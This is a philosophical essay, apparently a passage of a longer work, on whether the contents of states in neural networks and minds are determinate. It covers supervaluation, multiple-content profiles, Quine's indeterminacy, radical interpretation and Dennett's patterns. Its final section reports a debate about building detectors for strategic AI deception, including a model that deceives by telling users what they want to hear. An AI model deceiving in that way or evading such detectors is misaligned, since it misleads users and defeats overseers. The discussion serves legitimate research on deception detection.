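Field also distinguishes questions that have no answer from questions whose answer nobody can check. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was a fact about it anyway and Einstein did not. Physicists treat this as a real disagreement, so being impossible to verify must differ from having no answer. Field thinks there may be facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody can check. But he finds it "beyond belief" that there is such a fact about whether people before Newton were referring to mass or weight.

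### Truth on every acceptable reading

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gives a general rule for statements whose terms are not fully precise. A specification is a way of making the terms more precise. It is complete if it makes every statement either true or false, and admissible if it respects what the terms already mean. If *V* is the set of specifications that are both complete and admissible, then for any statement *S*:

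- *S* is true if and only if it is true on every *v* in *V*.
- *S* is false if and only if it is false on every *v* in *V*.
- Otherwise, *S* is neither true nor false.

This rule is called supervaluation. Fine describes it as a principle of non-pedantry, on which "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

He illustrates it with a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false. But "the blob is pink or red" is true and "the blob is pink and red" is false, because every way of drawing the border puts the blob on exactly one side. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because some ways of sharpening the words make it true and others make it false.

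These examples also show why adding a third value, "indefinite", to true and false does not solve the problem. Both conjunctions have two indefinite parts, yet one is false and the other is indefinite. So a conjunction's value depends on both the values of its parts and how those parts constrain each other.

Suppose that *dog* and *fluffy thing* are the two acceptable contents for a unit, and that each specification assigns the unit one of them. "The unit represents dogs" and "the unit represents fluffy things" are each true on one specification and false on the other, so neither sentence is true or false. But "the unit represents dogs or it represents fluffy things" is true on both specifications, and therefore true. A researcher who declines to choose between the two contents can assert this, and can deny that the unit represents helicopters, without claiming to know which content is right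 when there is no fact about that.

The position of "or" in her sentence matters because she is not saying that the unit has the single content *dog or fluffy thing*. That attribution is false, since neither specification gives the unit that content. If she conflated the two claims, she would face the disjunction problem again.

Supervaluation makes "the unit has exactly one content" true, because each specification gives the unit exactly one content. The sentence is true even though there is no particular content that the unit definitely has. Someone who wants to say that the unit really has two contents therefore needs a different theory.

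The acceptable reading of one state can also depend on how another is read. Field discusses an imaginary community that discovers complex numbers independently and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\\". The two roots are mathematically symmetrical, so no fact settles which of them is our *i*. But "/ is minus \\" is true, because every acceptable reading assigns the two symbols different roots. Similarly, if nothing settled whether the states in Shea's circuit for judging coloured dots concern the number of dots or the density of colour, "Both states concern the same thing" could still be true.

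Field discusses an argument, which he calls Williamson's puzzle, for the claim that every question has a determinate answer. Applied to the unit, it begins with the claim that the unit either represents dogs or does not. If it does, then it determinately does, and if it does not, then it determinately does not, so there is a determinate fact either way. Someone who accepts supervaluation can agree with the opening claim, since it is true on every specification, but reject the step from "the unit represents dogs" to "it is determinate that the unit represents dogs". That step fails on the specification that gives the unit the content *dog*, where the first sentence is true but the second is false because the unit does not represent dogs on the other specification.

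Fine admits it is counterintuitive that an "or" statement can be true when none of its parts is, and he defends the idea by comparing it to ambiguity. Suppose John went fishing, and someone says that either he went to the bank or he didn't. That is true whether "bank" means the side of a river or a place that holds money, but "John went to the bank" is true on only one of these meanings.

Fine likens an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague one to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin about how to complete it. The notes correspond to speakers' understanding of how they could make their words more precise. The comparison is limited because a unit in a network has no speakers who could decide what it will mean from now on. Engineers could train the network on sheepskin rugs, but that would change the unit rather than complete its old meaning.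 Fine's rule therefore applies most naturally to the researcher's own sentence, since she and her colleagues could agree on a more precise meaning for "represents".

### Several contents at once

A meaning can be inexact because it supplies too little or too much. Fine illustrates the difference with invented definitions of a "nice" number. One definition makes numbers above 15 nice and numbers below 13 not nice, but it supplies too little because it leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. In the other case, "nice" has two complete definitions, "above 15" and "above 14". Together they supply too much, since 15 is nice under the second but not the first. Fine treats vagueness as a case of too little meaning, while Karl Bergman treats the contents of simple states as a case of too much.

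Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, begins with the form that a theory of content usually takes. For each possible content *P*, the theory gives a condition *C*ₚ that a state must meet to have that content. Nothing in this form guarantees that a state will meet only one of the conditions. The state's indeterminacy profile is the set of every content whose condition it meets:

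profile(*R*) = {*P* : *R* meets *C*ₚ}

He illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory, on which a thought has the content *P* if the fact that *P* helped to cause it. While visiting his parents for Christmas, he thinks that his mother is tall. Her height of 180 centimetres helped to cause the thought, and so did the visit, because it let him notice her height. Both facts are therefore in the profile, but the fact that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the Moon is not, because it played no part in causing the thought.

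The crude theory is wrong, since nobody would say that a thought about their mother's height is also about Christmas. To tell good indeterminate theories from bad ones, Bergman proposes two tests that philosophers already apply to theories that assign a single content to each thought. A theory has theoretical adequacy if content, as the theory describes it, can do what we expect content to do, and extensional adequacy if it accounts well for the contents that people actually attribute.

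He applies the first test to a simple version of teleosemantics. On this version, a condition is among a state's contents if it had to hold for the state to relate to the world as it did when it helped the state's ancestors succeed. Content has three jobs:

- Setting norms. Each content in the profile sets its own standard, so a state can be correct in one respect and wrong in another. The more of these conditions hold, the more closely the present case resembles the past successes.
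- Making sense of behaviour. Striking at a passing speck makes sense if the speck is an insect. It also makes some sense if we know only that it is a speck, because in the animal's usual surroundings specks are usually insects.
- Carrying information. The state raises the probability that a speck is passing, and also the probability that an insect is passing. Someone who mentions both gives a fuller account of what the state indicates than someone who mentions one.

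A state can have several contents only because those contents are compatible. It could not indicate both that an insect is present and that none is, or prompt behaviour that suits both situations.

One could object that a correct representation is a true one, and that nothing is true only in some respects or to some degree. Bergman replies that perhaps only states resembling language are true or false. Or perhaps truth belongs to contents, in which case a state with several contents has several things that can be true. He concedes that the second reply would require him to explain how people can call things true by uttering a sentence if one sentence could be associated with several contents.

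Bergman thinks his view has an advantage on the second test. Specialists who know the same facts about a frog still disagree about what its state represents. In his earlier paper, Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the state has all the contents they propose. Their disagreement is weak evidence by itself, because specialists also disagree about questions that have one answer. But he can explain why they divide as Neander and Millikan do, because different contents suit their different explanatory interests. He still has to explain why cognitive scientists usually name only one content. He suggests they use it as shorthand for the profile, an idea he adapts from Frances Egan's pragmatism about content.

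Research on toads gives some independent support for the division of labour. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) discusses T5.2 cells in the toad's brain, which fire at worm-shaped objects and trigger the capture of prey. One group of cells excites them and another inhibits them, and the balance makes them sensitive to shape. The T5.2 cells also fire at a distasteful red earthworm that toads do not count as prey. The content *wormy* explains how the circuit processes what the toad sees, including the red earthworm. But it does not explain why their firing should lead the toad to attack, which is appropriate only if prey is present. Collier concludes that the cells represent both *wormy* and *prey*, and that a theory that allowed only one would leave something unexplained.

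### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a network classifies photographs by whether they show a dog, and one of its units fires for 400 of 1,000 test photographs. When the unit fires, the network usually outputs "dog", although other units sometimes outweigh it. The numbers are invented.

| What the photograph shows | Photographs | Unit fires | Network also answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
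| A fluffy dog | 300 | 285 | 276 |
| A smooth-haired dog | 100 | 15 | 12 |
| A fluffy thing that is not a dog | 100 | 90 | 24 |
| Neither | 500 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 316 |

Suppose also that the unit's training leaves two serious candidates, *dog* and *fluffy thing*. Bergman suggests scoring each content in a profile with two measures from the philosopher Manolo Martínez. One is the probability that the content holds, given that the state occurs. The other is the expected benefit when the state occurs and the content holds. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, the scores are:

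| Candidate | How often it holds when the unit fires | How often the network is right when it does |
|---|---|---|
| *Dog* | 300 of 400 (75%) | 288 of 300 (96%) |
| *Fluffy thing* | 375 of 400 (94%) | 300 of 375 (80%) |

Dogs and fluffy things each appear in 40% of the photographs, so the unit carries information about both, but more about fluffy things. The presence of a dog, however, better explains why acting on the unit's signal succeeds. Someone studying how the unit processes images would have reason to call it a fluffiness detector, while someone studying the network's accuracy would have reason to call it a dog detector.

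The accounts differ on which attributions are true. For this example Field's rule and Fine's give the same answers.

| Attribution | Field and Fine | Bergman |
|---|---|---|
| The unit represents dogs | Unsettled | True |
| The unit represents fluffy things | Unsettled | True |
| It represents dogs or it represents fluffy things | True | True |
| It represents both | False | True |
| It represents exactly one of the two | True | False |
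| It represents helicopters | False | False |

Field can also say that the unit *partially* represents dogs, which brings him closer to Bergman. But for Field, a unit that partially represents two things does not determinately represent either, while for Bergman, the unit meets the full condition for each content.

The accounts also apply to individual firings. The unit's firings at the 285 fluffy dogs are correct under both candidate contents, and its firings at the 10 photographs with neither a dog nor anything fluffy are wrong under both. The other 105 firings, at smooth-haired dogs and at fluffy things that are not dogs, are correct under one candidate and wrong under the other. Field and Fine would leave it unsettled whether these firings are correct, while Bergman would call each one correct in one respect and mistaken in another.

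Even so, a researcher can make definite claims about the unit's error rate. If its content is *dog*, it is wrong in 100 of its 400 firings, or 25%. If its content is *fluffy thing*, it is wrong in 25 of them, or about 6%. The claim that the unit is wrong more than 5% of the time is true on both candidates, so by Fine's rule it is true. The claim that it is wrong more than 10% of the time is true only if the content is *dog*, so it is unsettled. The first claim answers the worry that a state with no single content could never misrepresent anything.

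The scores do not determine which contents belong in the profile. *Dog or fluffy thing* holds in 390 of the 400 firings (97.5% on the first measure), and the network is right in 312 of those (80% on the second). It therefore does better than *fluffy thing* on one measure and equally well on the other. Any reason for leaving it out has to come from the theory of content rather than the test photographs.

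### Whether this is vagueness

In his earlier paper, Bergman defended multiple contents by comparing them with vagueness. Almost everyone accepts that people communicate well with vague words. He said this is possible because a vague word leaves open only a limited range of meanings. For example, no acceptable precise meaning of "bald" would apply to an electron.

He contrasted this with a problem that Saul Kripke raised about rules. Someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 might have been following the rule for addition, or another rule, "quus", that gives the same answers for those numbers but different answers for larger ones. If only past use fixes the rule, any future answer is allowed, and meaning disappears. Bergman thought that the possible contents of a simple state, like the possible meanings of "bald", were limited. They range from what the system detects most easily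 to what benefits it most.

He already saw that although everyone would call some people bald, some states may have no uncontroversial cases. For example, an animal might have a state that can occur when food is present without its usual visual cue, and when the cue is present without food. Theorists who disagree about the state's content would then disagree about whether it was correct in each case.

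By 2024 Bergman had found a more serious problem. If vagueness were a matter of having several contents, "my mother is tall" would have contents such as *my mother is at least 179.9 cm tall*, *at least 180.0 cm tall* and *at least 180.1 cm tall*. The list has to start and stop somewhere, but the acceptable ways of making "tall" precise seem to have no sharp limit, just as being tall has none. Philosophers call this lack of a sharp limit higher-order vagueness. Supervaluation faces the same difficulty because it requires a definite set of acceptable specifications.

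Bergman argues that giving a sentence several profiles cannot blur the edge. Suppose a state had two profiles, {*P*, *Q*} and {*Q*, *R*}. It would have to meet the conditions for *P* and *Q* to have the first, and those for *Q* and *R* to have the second. It would then meet all three conditions, so its only profile would be {*P*, *Q*, *R*}. Every attempt to add a higher level of indeterminacy likewise produces one longer list.

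Fine's specifications are alternatives, so they do not merge in this way. If it is unsettled whether {*P*, *Q*} or {*Q*, *R*} is the set of acceptable readings, then *Q* is definitely acceptable, while the status of *P* and *R* is unsettled. Fine extends this idea into a hierarchy of sets of specifications, sets of those sets, and so on. A critic can still point out that a statement either is or is not true throughout the whole hierarchy. But Fine's account allows borderline cases of borderline cases, which Bergman's profiles do not.

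Bergman prefers an explanation of vagueness that he finds in Millikan's work. On this explanation, a word like "tall" stays in use because it helps people communicate, which it does when they apply it to things close enough to a clear example. The required closeness varies with the situation, and no exact distance is common to all the successful uses. So for any exact height, it is unsettled whether that height gives the meaning of "tall". A state with several contents, by contrast, definitely meets the condition for having each of them. Bergman concludes that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, one that doesn't support his view. This removes his original reason for taking the view seriously, so the case for it now depends on the roles that the several contents play.

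The two phenomena can still occur together. In the example, *dog* and *fluffy thing* are both in the unit's profile, and each is vague. Membership in the profile could be vague too. Training changes a network in many small steps, and a property might contribute a lot, a little, or almost nothing to the network's success. If "contributed to success" has no sharp boundary, some contents will be borderline members. Bergman's argument about higher levels does not rule this out, because it assumes that a state either clearly meets each condition or clearly fails it.

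### Whether attributions become too easy

If a state can have many contents, a researcher who attributes one has a good chance of being right. Two laboratories could publish different labels for the same unit, and both could be true. Critics can fairly object that this removes the reason for testing a label and doesn't fit how scientists argue about whether a brain area represents goals or movements.

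Bergman replies that semantic indeterminacy "need not mean that anything goes". In the example, *helicopter* is not in the unit's profile, because helicopters had nothing to do with the unit's past success. Neither is *sheepskin rug*, even though rugs activate the unit, because firing at rugs made the network's answers worse. Bergman's earlier version also excludes background conditions, such as oxygen in the air for an animal, or presumably a working power supply for a network. These have to hold for every state in the system, so they cannot be what one state represents as opposed to another. On this view, experiments could still show that a proposed content is not in the profile or that one content scores higher than another, but the laboratories could no longer establish that theirs is the only correct label.

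Learning can shorten the list of candidate contents further. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore a passing speck if it has just heard the pop of an air gun. If its state represented specks, the frog would now miss specks that are there, so learning would have made it worse at representing. It seems better to say that the state represented food all along and that the frog has become better at recognising it. Bergman concedes that the argument is not conclusive, because the content might have changed as the frog learned.

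Bergman's own formula admits more contents than this reply suggests, because it admits any condition that follows from the full set of conditions behind past success. If a dog was present, it follows that a dog or a helicopter was present, so the formula admits *dog or helicopter*. It also faces a version of the quus problem, since *dog before 2030 or rug afterwards* fits every past success. Bergman thinks a defender may exclude such contents by insisting on natural similarities between past and present cases, without having to define "natural". That is reasonable, but defenders of a single content make the same appeal to natural properties.

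Other unwanted contents are natural. The image on the frog's retina was also part of every past success, so it belongs in the profile, although hardly anyone thinks that the frog represents that image. For an image classifier, the equivalent is a pattern of pixel values. Bergman leaves open whether to accept such contents or add a condition that excludes them. The choice matters more for classifiers than for frogs, because a researcher who doubts that a network has the concept of a dog may suspect that it represents a pixel pattern instead. If every profile includes such a pattern, finding one will not count against the label "dog".

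## The view that the attribution describes the whole system

Interpretationism is the view that a system has a mental state if attributing that state best explains its behaviour. On this view, "the network has the concept of a dog" describes how the whole network deals with pictures, and no single unit has to represent dogs. Defenders of a single content and defenders of several contents, by contrast, both assume that the dog unit itself represents something. Much of the support for interpretationism comes from W. V. Quine, who argued that nothing about a speaker settles what her words refer to.

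### Quine's argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's best-known example. A translator meets a man whose language nobody has studied. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". Once she has worked out his words for "yes" and "no", she points at other rabbits and then at an owl, asking "Gavagai?" each time. He says yes to the rabbits and no to the owl.

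A second translator guesses "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", meaning a part that is still on the rabbit, such as its ear. His guess passes every test hers does, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one. She might try to refute him by pointing to the ear and then to the foot, and asking the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, he seems to mean the whole animal. Quine replies that she has assumed a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", someone talking about rabbit parts would also say yes.

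The argument then runs as follows.

1. What people mean can depend only on physical facts. For Quine, the relevant ones are facts about what speakers would agree or disagree with in each situation.
2. Rival translations fit all of those facts.
3. If the physical facts leave a question open, there is no further fact that answers it.
4. So no fact settles which translation is right, or what "gavagai" refers to.

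Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that accepting a theory of the physical world settles what there is to say about trees, but two translators who accept the same theory can still translate a speaker differently. Other critics, including John Searle, think Quine's conclusion is absurd because it also applies to our own words, so a speaker could not know what she herself means by "rabbit".

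Quine thought that translation was possible. The translator has good practical reasons to choose "rabbit", since it makes conversation with the speaker easier. A researcher could defend the label "dog" in the same way, as the most convenient of several labels that fit.

### A permutation of three things

Quine's more general argument uses a proxy function, which he defined as "any explicit one-to-one transformation" of the things we talk about (quoted in Reynolds, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*). This argument does not depend on the fact that rabbits and their parts always occur together.

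Suppose a world contains only a dog called Rex, a cat called Tom and a helicopter called Huey. Let the function *f* send Rex to Tom, Tom to Huey and Huey to Rex. We reinterpret every word by applying *f* to whatever it ordinarily refers to or applies to.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | Rex | Tom |
| "Tom" | Tom | Huey |
| "Huey" | Huey | Rex |
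| "is a dog" | Rex | Tom |
| "has legs" | Rex, Tom | Tom, Huey |
| "weighs more than" | Huey–Rex, Huey–Tom, Rex–Tom | Rex–Tom, Rex–Huey, Tom–Huey |

On the permuted interpretation, "Rex is a dog" says that Tom is among the things to which "is a dog" applies. He is, so the sentence is still true. "Huey has legs" is still false, because "Huey" now refers to Rex, and "has legs" applies only to Tom and Huey. "Huey weighs more than Tom" is still true, because the pair Rex–Huey is on the new list. This always works because *f* is one-to-one. If *E* is the set of things to which a predicate applies, then

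*x* is in *E* if and only if *f*(*x*) is in *f*(*E*)

Sentences built from these with "not", "and", "every" and so on keep their truth values too. Three things can be permuted in six ways, counting the one that moves nothing, and ten things in 3,628,800. Donald Davidson gave a geographical version, in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

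J. R. G. Williams reduces arguments like this to two premises in *The price of inscrutability* (2008). The first is that a theory of meaning succeeds if and only if it gives every whole sentence the right meaning. The second is that many ways of assigning referents to words pass this test. Williams proves the second premise for languages far richer than the example above, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first.

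Williams also distinguishes moderate from extreme versions of the conclusion. A moderate version is that no fact settles whether "rabbit" applies to rabbits or to their undetached parts, while an extreme one is that "London" might as well refer to Sydney. He thinks the extreme version has unacceptable consequences. The same kind of argument shows that no fact rules out that a word changes its referent from one moment to the next. But when we reason from "Rex is a dog" and "every dog has legs" to "Rex has legs", we rely on the words keeping their referents.

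### What carries over to a network

Quine's speaker utters sentences, whereas a chess program only makes moves. But Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, points out that the indeterminacy thesis does not depend on the story about translation. The thesis assumes that facts about meaning depend on facts of other kinds. This assumption is as plausible for a network as for a person, since whatever a network represents must depend on things like its weights, training and surroundings.

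The permutation itself is harder to apply to networks. Suppose a classifier has one internal state for dogs, one for cats and one for helicopters, and prints a word for each. We could permute the contents of the three states and the meanings of the three words together, and every correct answer would remain correct. But researchers can compare each state directly with the pictures, without relying on the network's answers, and they would find that one state occurs with dogs and hardly ever with helicopters. If that correlation counts as evidence of content, Williams's first premise is false of networks, and the permutation that assigns helicopters to the dog state fails.

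Hilary Putnam replied to proposals of this kind that a theorist who adds "a state represents what it correlates with" has only added another sentence, and the permutation can reinterpret "correlates" along with everything else. A common answer to Putnam is that the correlation itself, not the sentence describing it, determines what the state represents. If that is right, extreme indeterminacy does not apply to networks, but the moderate kind does. Every picture of a rabbit is also a picture of rabbit parts, so correlation with pictures cannot settle which of the two a state represents. *Dog* and *fluffy thing* are easier to distinguish, because some dogs have smooth coats.

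### Interpreting from behaviour, physics and computation

Davidson turned Quine's story into a general method, which he called radical interpretation. The interpreter observes which sentences a speaker holds true and in what circumstances. She needs to know what the speaker believes to work out what he means, and vice versa, so Davidson (1974) argues in *Belief and the basis of meaning* that she has to settle both at once. She does this by following a principle of charity, choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker's behaviour most intelligible.

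Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can decide that he means *green* by "blue" and has a true belief, or that he means *blue* and has a false one. Davidson thinks no fact settles which is right, as long as the interpreter is consistent afterwards. When the dog unit responds to a sheepskin rug, the interpreter can likewise attribute either an unexpected content or a mistake. An interpreter who follows the principle of charity will usually choose whichever makes better sense of the rest of the behaviour, and sometimes that means attributing a mistake.

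Davidson did not conclude, as Quine did, that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Suppose the temperature on three successive days is 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius, which is 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The second number is twice the first only in Celsius, so "twice as warm" tells us about the scale. The two daily rises are equal on both scales, so "it warmed by the same amount each day" tells us about the weather. By the same reasoning, a claim about a network is a claim about the network itself only if it holds on every equally good interpretation. (Davidson himself denied that creatures without language have thoughts, so he would not have applied the method to most networks.)

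David Lewis's *Radical interpretation* (1974) gives the interpreter much more evidence. Lewis imagines a man called Karl and asks what all the physical facts about him imply about his beliefs, desires and meanings. These facts include the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. Lewis then imposes six constraints, four of which mainly concern language: Karl is truthful, the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules, his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and his meanings and attitudes stay the same whichever language the interpreter describes them in. The other two, which an interpreter could also apply to a system that never says anything, require that Karl mostly believes and desires what he ought to, and that his attitudes give him reasons for what he does.

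Lewis expected some mild indeterminacy to remain, including the choice between rabbits and short stages in a rabbit's life. He did not expect two interpretations to satisfy all six constraints perfectly but give Karl radically different beliefs. If someone found such a pair, he said, it would show only that we had not found all the constraints. This makes his position hard to test, since any counterexample becomes a reason to add a constraint. McCarthy also argues that modest principles can resolve the indeterminacies that naturally arise, but he finds that many incompatible descriptions of even a simple language satisfy Davidson's and Lewis's constraints, if any do.

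For people, Lewis's project is a thought experiment, because nobody has a complete physical description of Karl. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for AI systems it is closer to a practical task. In his version, computational interpretation, the interpreter starts with a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its environment. From these, the interpreter works out the system's attitudes, such as its goals, its models of the world and the probabilities it assigns. A log of a chess program's attitudes might record the goal of winning, an estimated 80% chance that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move.

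Chalmers gives two reasons why a list of active concepts is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. And even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or just a supposition. He also warns against mistaking a trait for a concept. Researchers found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user, and labelled it "sycophancy". But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and perhaps a model can too. The label may describe how the whole system is behaving rather than anything it represents.

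Chalmers says that theories of content generally rely on two principles. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the other is that it represents what the system uses it to deal with. He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use works better for those concepts but often leaves their content indeterminate. Combining the two principles narrows the range of interpretations but does not guarantee that only one remains. Computational interpretation therefore gives the interpreter more evidence than Davidson allowed, but it does not by itself answer Quine's argument for indeterminacy.

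### Comparing one network with another

In a 1983 postscript to "Radical Interpretation", Lewis wrote that he had stated his problem too individualistically, because Karl is a member of a kind and not a unique being. Networks also come in kinds. Researchers can train the same design many times from different random starting weights and compare the results. This suggests a reply to Quine. If independently trained networks all arrange their states in the same pattern, that pattern may limit what the states can be about.

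Quine's permutation is easy to confuse with reordering the units in a network. If we swap two units in a hidden layer and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the network computes the same function. The swap changes the positions of the vehicles, but each vehicle keeps its content. Quine's permutation leaves the network as it is and changes what we say its states refer to.

Because of these swaps, researchers cannot compare networks by matching the first unit in one to the first unit in another, but they can compare the distances between states within each network. Suppose the states for dogs, wolves and helicopters lie at certain distances from each other in one network, and at similar distances in a second network with quite different weights.

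| Pair of states | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 2.1 |
| Dog and helicopter | 7 | 6.8 |
| Wolf and helicopter | 6 | 6.2 |

There are six ways to match the three states of the first network with those of the second. Matching each state with its counterpart for the same category fits best. If we swap dogs and helicopters, a distance of 2 must correspond to one of 6.2. But if we swap only dogs and wolves, no distance is off by more than 0.8, and ordinary variation between training runs could hide a difference of that size. So the comparison is good at ruling out matches between very different states, but poor at ruling out matches between similar ones.

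Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell tried something like this in 2000. They trained small networks to classify colours, using different numbers of hidden units and different ways of encoding the input, and found that the distances between states were highly correlated across networks. Their result supports the claim that differently built systems can share a structure. It provides a way to translate one network's states into another's, and Quine's argument was originally about translation.

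We cannot tell from shared structure alone what the states refer to. Two networks could match perfectly in structure whether both had states for rabbits or both had states for undetached rabbit parts. To get from structure to reference, we need a further rule, for example that states lie close together when the things they represent are similar. A follower of Quine can permute similarity as well, by calling two things "similar" whenever the things that *f* swapped them for are similar in the ordinary sense. Lewis would answer that ordinary similarity is natural and the permuted kind is not. Shared structure counts against extreme permutations if we add either Lewis's answer or the direct correlations between states and pictures, but otherwise it does not weaken Quine's argument.

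### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett accepted much of what Quine said about interpretation but still thought that attributions of belief could be true. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary for AI safety researchers, describes Dennett's three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its designers built it to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

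A person playing against a strong chess program usually takes the intentional stance. She cannot predict its moves from its circuits, but she can predict them fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threats on the board. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it "really" has them. Whether the strategy succeeds is still an objective matter, because it succeeds only if there is a pattern in the behaviour.

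In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item. Suppose a classifier answers yes or no to each of 1,000 photographs. Listing its answers takes 1,000 bits. Someone who has the photographs could instead state a rule and list the exceptions. If there are *k* exceptions, picking out the right set of them takes

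log₂ C(1000, *k*) bits

where C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* photographs from 1,000. With invented numbers of exceptions, three rules compare as follows.

| The network says yes when the photograph shows | Exceptions | Bits needed to list them |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 40 | 238 |
| A fluffy thing | 60 | 323 |
| A helicopter | 400 | 966 |

Each rule also takes a few bits to state. The first two rules save many bits, and the third saves almost none. So the network's answers contain a real dog pattern and a real fluffiness pattern, but hardly any helicopter pattern. The attribution "it has the concept of a helicopter" is then false, whatever the researcher's purpose.

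Here the dog rule predicts better, but Dennett thinks two interpretations can sometimes predict equally well, leaving "a tie for first". He thinks no further fact could then break the tie. A coarse attribution would suit such a case well, since it includes only what the tied interpretations have in common.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, also denies that a theory has to find the one true content of a state, but her claim is a different one. In her view, the core of a computational theory is a description of the mathematical function a mechanism computes. When researchers add that the mechanism represents edges or flies, they are giving a gloss, which they choose in order to connect the mathematics to the task they want to explain.

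A filter that takes three neighbouring numbers and subtracts the first from the third returns 40 when given 10, 10 and 50. If the numbers are the brightness of three pixels, a vision researcher will say the filter has detected an edge. If they are the loudness of a recording at three moments, an audio engineer will say it has detected the start of a sound. The filter does the same computation in both cases, and neither description is wrong.

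On Dennett's view, an attribution is true or false according to whether the system's behaviour has a certain pattern, and a change in the researcher's aims does not change that pattern. Egan's view concerns the explanation, so a researcher whose aims change may have reason to change the gloss even though the system is the same and she has found no error. If two laboratories label the same unit "dog" and "fluffy thing", a follower of Dennett will ask which label predicts more of the network's behaviour, while a follower of Egan will first ask what each laboratory was trying to explain.

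Egan's account fits how researchers choose between labels, but it does less to explain why a label helps with untested cases. If "dog" is only a gloss, its success on new photographs must come from the function the network computes and the surroundings in which it computes it. Egan can accept this, because she thinks those facts limit which glosses are useful. Dennett would say that the same facts make the attribution true. A researcher can also hold both views about different claims, treating "the network recognises dogs" as a pattern and "this unit means *dog*" as a gloss.

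### Deception without a deception part

If attributions describe whole systems, there may be nothing in particular inside a system that corresponds to them. This matters to researchers who hope to find deception in AI systems by looking at their internals. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Angelou and Smith argue that this hope depends on an assumption nobody has established. They mean strategic deception, in which a system acts on beliefs about what other agents think and how they will respond. A model trained to always say that the sky is green is not deceptive in this sense.

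Angelou and Smith separate two levels of description. At the intentional level, we say that a model believes something or has decided to refuse. At the algorithmic level, we say what its internal variables do. In the convenient case, which they call a simple correspondence, one variable matches one intentional state. The direction in language models that controls refusal seems to be an example. They describe three other possibilities:

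- The state could consist of several simpler states, and only these would match particular variables.
- The network could store the same thing in several overlapping ways, and use one or another depending on how the user phrases a question.
- The state could be tacit, meaning that it emerges from the working of the whole system and matches no part of it.

Their example of a tacit state is a chess machine that searches through possible moves and knows that one is better than another. They say this knowledge lies in the search process as a whole, and no single fact about the algorithm reveals it. The example is debatable, since many such machines finish a search with a score for each move that anyone could compare. An older example of Dennett's avoids this problem. A programmer says of a rival chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. This description helps predict its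 play, although the program contains no such explicit rule.

Angelou and Smith suggest that if deception is tacit, looking for the part of the system that does it might be a category mistake. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

A reader who replied to the post thought "category mistake" was too strong, because some intentional states, such as refusal, have useful internal counterparts. The reader added that even in the worst case we could point to the whole network, and that narrowing this down to half of the network would be progress. Smith answered that they did not disagree by much, but that if a state belongs to the whole model, it is a mistake to look for the circuit that implements it.

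To get round the problem, the same reader suggested that *the model believes that Paris is the capital of France* might match something simple inside the model. Researchers could then detect every case in which a model believes one thing and says another, which would cover all intentional lying and, with it, strategic deception. Smith doubted that a method that works for fixed facts about the world would also work for claims such as *this safeguard is adequate*. Smith also doubted that detecting lies would cover all deception, since a model could deceive without lying by saying whatever it predicted a user wanted to hear, without keeping track of whether it was true.

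Another reader thought partial methods could have great practical value even if nobody solved the general problem. Smith conceded that the post had perhaps been overconfident, and that a probe trained to recognise one kind of bad behaviour might not need a general solution. But somebody still has to label the training examples as lies or honest statements, which requires judging what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith and Chughtai, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The research organisation FAR.AI is more hopeful, arguing in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that methods using internal representations are more promising than monitoring from outside, which has structural limits.

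Interpretationism remains reasonable after this exchange. Nobody in it showed that deception has no internal counterpart, and the refusal direction shows that some intentional states have one. But any detector learns from labels that come from interpreting the whole system, so if those labels are unreliable, a detector that reproduces them perfectly will be unreliable too.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

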